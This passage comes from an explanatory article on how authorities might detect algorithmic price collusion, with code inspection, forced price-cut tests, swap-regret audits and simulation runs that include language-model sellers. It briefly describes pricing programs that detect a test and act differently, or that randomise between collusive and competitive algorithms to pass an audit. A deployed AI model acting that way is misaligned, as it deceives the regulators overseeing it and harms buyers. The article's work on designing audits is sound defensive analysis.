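| Its update uses the rival's price | FTRL, full-information regret matching, weighted fictitious play | 0 | 0.67 |
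| Any part of it uses the rival's price | The same three and PPO | 0 | 1.33 |
| It never chooses at random | UCB, weighted fictitious play | 6 | Infinite |
| It experiments without randomness | UCB | Infinite | Infinite |

An infinite ratio means that the rule flagged no competitive learner. With only six competitive learners, this is weak evidence, because a rule that flags 39% of such learners overall has about a 5% chance of flagging none of the six. The self-play column contains a single collusive learner, so the measured detection rate can only be 0 or 1. The ten seeds per market don't add cases, because they repeat the same learners with the same settings. It is also easy to write a rule that fits the results once they are known.

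The round robin left out Q-learning, which usually explores at random and has kept prices high in many simulations. Adding it to the self-play column as a second collusive learner lowers the ratio from 6 to 3 for the rule that flags learners that never choose at random. If the Q-learner remembers its rival's last price, the ratio for any use of that price rises from 0 to 0.75.

### What an inspector can certify from the design

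An inspector can reach firmer conclusions when a proof covers the learning rule. For example, BM-RM has no swap regret in the long run, so an inspector who confirms that both sellers in a winner-takes-all market implement it correctly can predict near-competitive prices without running either program.

The prediction holds only under the assumptions of the proof, and it may take a long time to come true. In the round robin, two BM-RM sellers settled at competitive prices after about four million periods, which is 7.6 years if they changed prices every minute.

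*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) describes a stricter form of static testing. The authority would write a formal specification that excludes certain properties, and each seller would have to submit a proof that its program meets the specification. This would reduce the risk of human error in reading code, but someone must still find properties worth excluding.

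Reading the learned values can establish more than reading the code. In the analysis by Chica and colleagues, lock-in requires every seller's table to meet certain conditions. Lock-in at the high price is ruled out if even one seller's table rates another price higher after a round in which everyone charged the high price, because that seller will then move the market away from that outcome.

The design doesn't show which rivals a program will face or how its learning will develop. A firm can also edit a prompt, change a setting or install an update after the inspection.

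Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) also object in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that reading code requires costly expert work and may expose developers' trade secrets.

### Forced price cuts and price benchmarks

To test for punishment, an auditor can freeze a program and feed it two histories that differ only in the rival's last price, such as 1.78 and 1.60. If the program sets a lower price after 1.60 than after 1.78, the auditor calculates whether that reduction would make undercutting unprofitable. Harrington suggests repeating this comparison for a representative sample of cost and demand conditions.

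This test misses spurious collusion. Q-learners can charge the high price after every history, even one in which a rival has just undercut them. Chica and colleagues call this pattern naive collusion and prove that it is an equilibrium only if the high price is an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

The test can also flag competitive sellers. After a rival cuts its price, a seller using weighted fictitious play forecasts that the rival's price will be lower and cuts its own to win customers. An auditor could mistake this competition for punishment.

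An auditor therefore also needs to know whether the price was too high to begin with, which depends on costs and demand. Hartline and his co-authors simulated a market in which each buyer values each seller's product at a random amount between 0 and 1. With costs of 0.1 and 0.2, the most profitable equilibrium prices are 0.50 and 0.55. Two Q-learners without memory mostly settled at 0.60 and 0.65.

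An auditor who sees only the final prices cannot tell whether a price of 0.60 is evidence of a problem or of competition, because that depends on the seller's cost. If the first seller's cost is 0.1, it earns 0.169 per round at a price of 0.60 and could earn about 0.176 at 0.50. If its cost were 0.3, a price of 0.60 would be the most profitable on its list, given its rival's price. Demand is just as hard to establish as cost. The estimated elasticity for US apartments, for example, has been revised by a large amount.

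### Auditing a seller's regret

The 2024 audit by Hartline and colleagues tests whether a seller has been making good use of its own information, and requires neither the code nor a benchmark price. A seller counts as plausibly non-collusive if its calibrated regret (also called swap regret) tends to zero for at least one plausible cost.

In every round, the seller's program records the price it charged, the quantity it sold and the probability it gave each price. The auditor then follows these steps:

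1. Estimate what the seller would have sold at the prices it didn't charge.
2. For each price the seller did charge, find the replacement that would have earned the most, and add up the gains.
3. Repeat the calculation for every plausible cost and keep the lowest total.
4. Add a margin for statistical error and compare the result with a threshold.

The estimate in step 1 uses the seller's own random choices and needs no information about rivals' prices. Suppose the seller charges 5 in a randomly chosen 10% of rounds, and would sell to 40% of buyers at that price in any round. For each round when the seller charged 5, the auditor divides 0.4 by 0.1 and enters 4. For every other round, the auditor enters 0. The average over all rounds is 0.4, the correct share.

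The original method works only if the seller has some chance of choosing each price in every round. This excludes many reasonable sellers, such as one that will charge 2.99 but never 3.00. In the 2025 refinement, Hartline and colleagues drop this requirement and assume the worst about untried prices, given that sales do not rise with the price.

For example, suppose a seller with a unit cost of 2 can charge 5, 6 or 7 and always charges 6. It sells to half the buyers, so it earns 2 per potential buyer. At a price of 7, it could have sold to at most half of them and earned at most 2.5. At 5, it might have sold to all of them and earned 3. The auditor therefore records a regret of 1, the difference between 3 and 2, even if a price of 5 would have attracted hardly any new customers.

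The refinement places the burden of proof on the seller, so it can catch sellers that a deviation test misses. Q-learners that never tried undercutting have no data to show that it would have been unprofitable. A competitive seller that never experiments may fail for the same reason, so passing the audit can require deliberate price tests.

### Why external regret was too weak

An easier audit would test only external regret, by checking whether the seller could have earned more at one fixed price. The 2024 study rejects this test because a seller with private information about demand could use it to collude and still pass. The 2025 study shows that the problem remains when neither seller has such information.

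The proof concerns mean-based learners, which favour the prices that would have earned most so far and can reach a Nash equilibrium when they compete with each other. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which a rival using a different strategy can get any mean-based seller to charge high prices for a fixed share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they could in any outcome without swap regret, yet neither has external regret in the long run, so both would pass an audit of external regret.

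An audit of swap regret would catch at least one of them. But the authority has to audit every seller, because a seller with no swap regret can still end up charging high prices if its rival leads it there.

Uncertainty about costs is a more serious weakness. In the simulation with the two Q-learners, the first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its true cost but pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible. The program had the correct cost, so the seller could pass without anyone lying. Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating which costs are reasonable in the industry, and note that the law could require third-party software to record the costs that sellers enter.

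The audit may also need a great deal of data. If there are ten prices and the seller charges each at least 5% of the time, the 2025 formula requires about 290 million rounds to distinguish, with 95% confidence, a regret of 5% of the highest price from one of 10%. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, and the simulation used only a million rounds, but the method still suits large online markets better than a local petrol station.

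Finally, the audit evaluates only one run of the program. A program could toss a coin at the start and then run either a collusive or a competitive algorithm. The records would cover only the algorithm that ran, and Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit of such records can recover the program's average regret. If the coin selected the competitive algorithm, the audit would clear the seller, even though someone reading the code would find both algorithms.

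### Inputs, opponents and time

Tests before release avoid some of these problems because the authority can choose the costs and demand. But it can try only a small part of what the program might encounter. With fifteen prices and one round of memory, an auditor can query all 225 combinations of two sellers' prices. With three rounds of memory, there are 11.4 million combinations. For a language model that reads 100 periods of prices, sales and notes, testing every combination is impractical.

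A program could also behave differently when it detects a test. The 2024 paper by Hartline and colleagues gives the example of Volkswagen's emissions scandal. Reading the code can help reveal this, at least when the developer wrote the detection rule explicitly.

The choice of opponent can reverse a result. Bichler and colleagues tested the same kind of language-model seller against two opponents, with a single run for each. The first opponent was a simple rule that raised its price after a sale and lowered it after a period without one. Both sellers reached the price ceiling in period 21 and stayed there. The second was coin betting, a learner that uses its rival's price to evaluate every option. The language-model seller kept its prices high at first but stopped doing so after about 200 periods, and both prices fell to about 0.19, roughly halfway back towards the competitive range.

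An auditor who stopped that second run after 200 periods would have overestimated the final price. Stopping early can also hide a problem. When four language-model sellers competed, their early attempts to raise prices failed, but all four kept their prices at the ceiling from period 74 onwards.

Many programs keep learning after a test. Harrington notes that the rule a program uses today may differ from the one that set last year's suspicious prices. He suggests programming the learning algorithm to test its pricing rule regularly and, where possible, to avoid prohibited rules. Hartline and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Chassang and Ortner, in which each seller must attach a monitoring program that keeps its regret low. An inspector could check for either safeguard in the code, even if the pricing rule is too complicated to read.

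### A procedure that uses both

An authority could combine the methods in the following order.

1. *Inspect the whole deployment.* The inspector looks for restricted data, rules that block price cuts, and code that recognises a test. For a language model, the inspection also covers the prompt, the notes, the format of the history and how often the model decides. If the program keeps no trace of rivals' prices or of its own past sales, the inspector can rule out punishment. If a proof covers the learning rule, the inspector can rule out whatever the proof excludes, provided the market and the rivals meet its assumptions. High prices due to poor learning remain possible.

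2. *Train the program repeatedly against likely rivals.* These should include a copy of the program and several different algorithms, in markets with various costs and demand conditions. The authority knows the competitive price in each simulated market, so it can measure the outcome directly. If none of 300 independent runs under given conditions ends at high prices, it can be 95% confident that the true rate under those conditions is below 1%. It can't extend this conclusion to rivals it left out.

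3. *Investigate the runs that end at high prices.* The auditor freezes the programs, forces price cuts and rises of different sizes, and calculates each seller's best plan against the others. If a better plan includes undercutting, the threat of punishment isn't strong enough to explain why the seller keeps its price high. The auditor can rule out punishment altogether only if the program is simple enough to query in every situation.

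4. *Audit the sellers after release.* Each seller logs its prices, sales, choice probabilities and costs, along with any human overrides and changes of model or prompt. If every seller passes a swap-regret audit at its true cost, the authority can rule out large and persistent overpricing during the period covered, in markets where low swap regret implies competitive prices. A new version of the program or a new type of rival sends the authority back to the first step.

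An inspector could not clear PPO in the round robin, because it uses its rival's price and is not guaranteed to price competitively. Self-play would not reveal a problem, but tests against UCB and weighted fictitious play would. If the authority had left both rivals out of its simulations, an audit after release could still catch the missed price cuts, but buyers would have paid the higher prices in the meantime.
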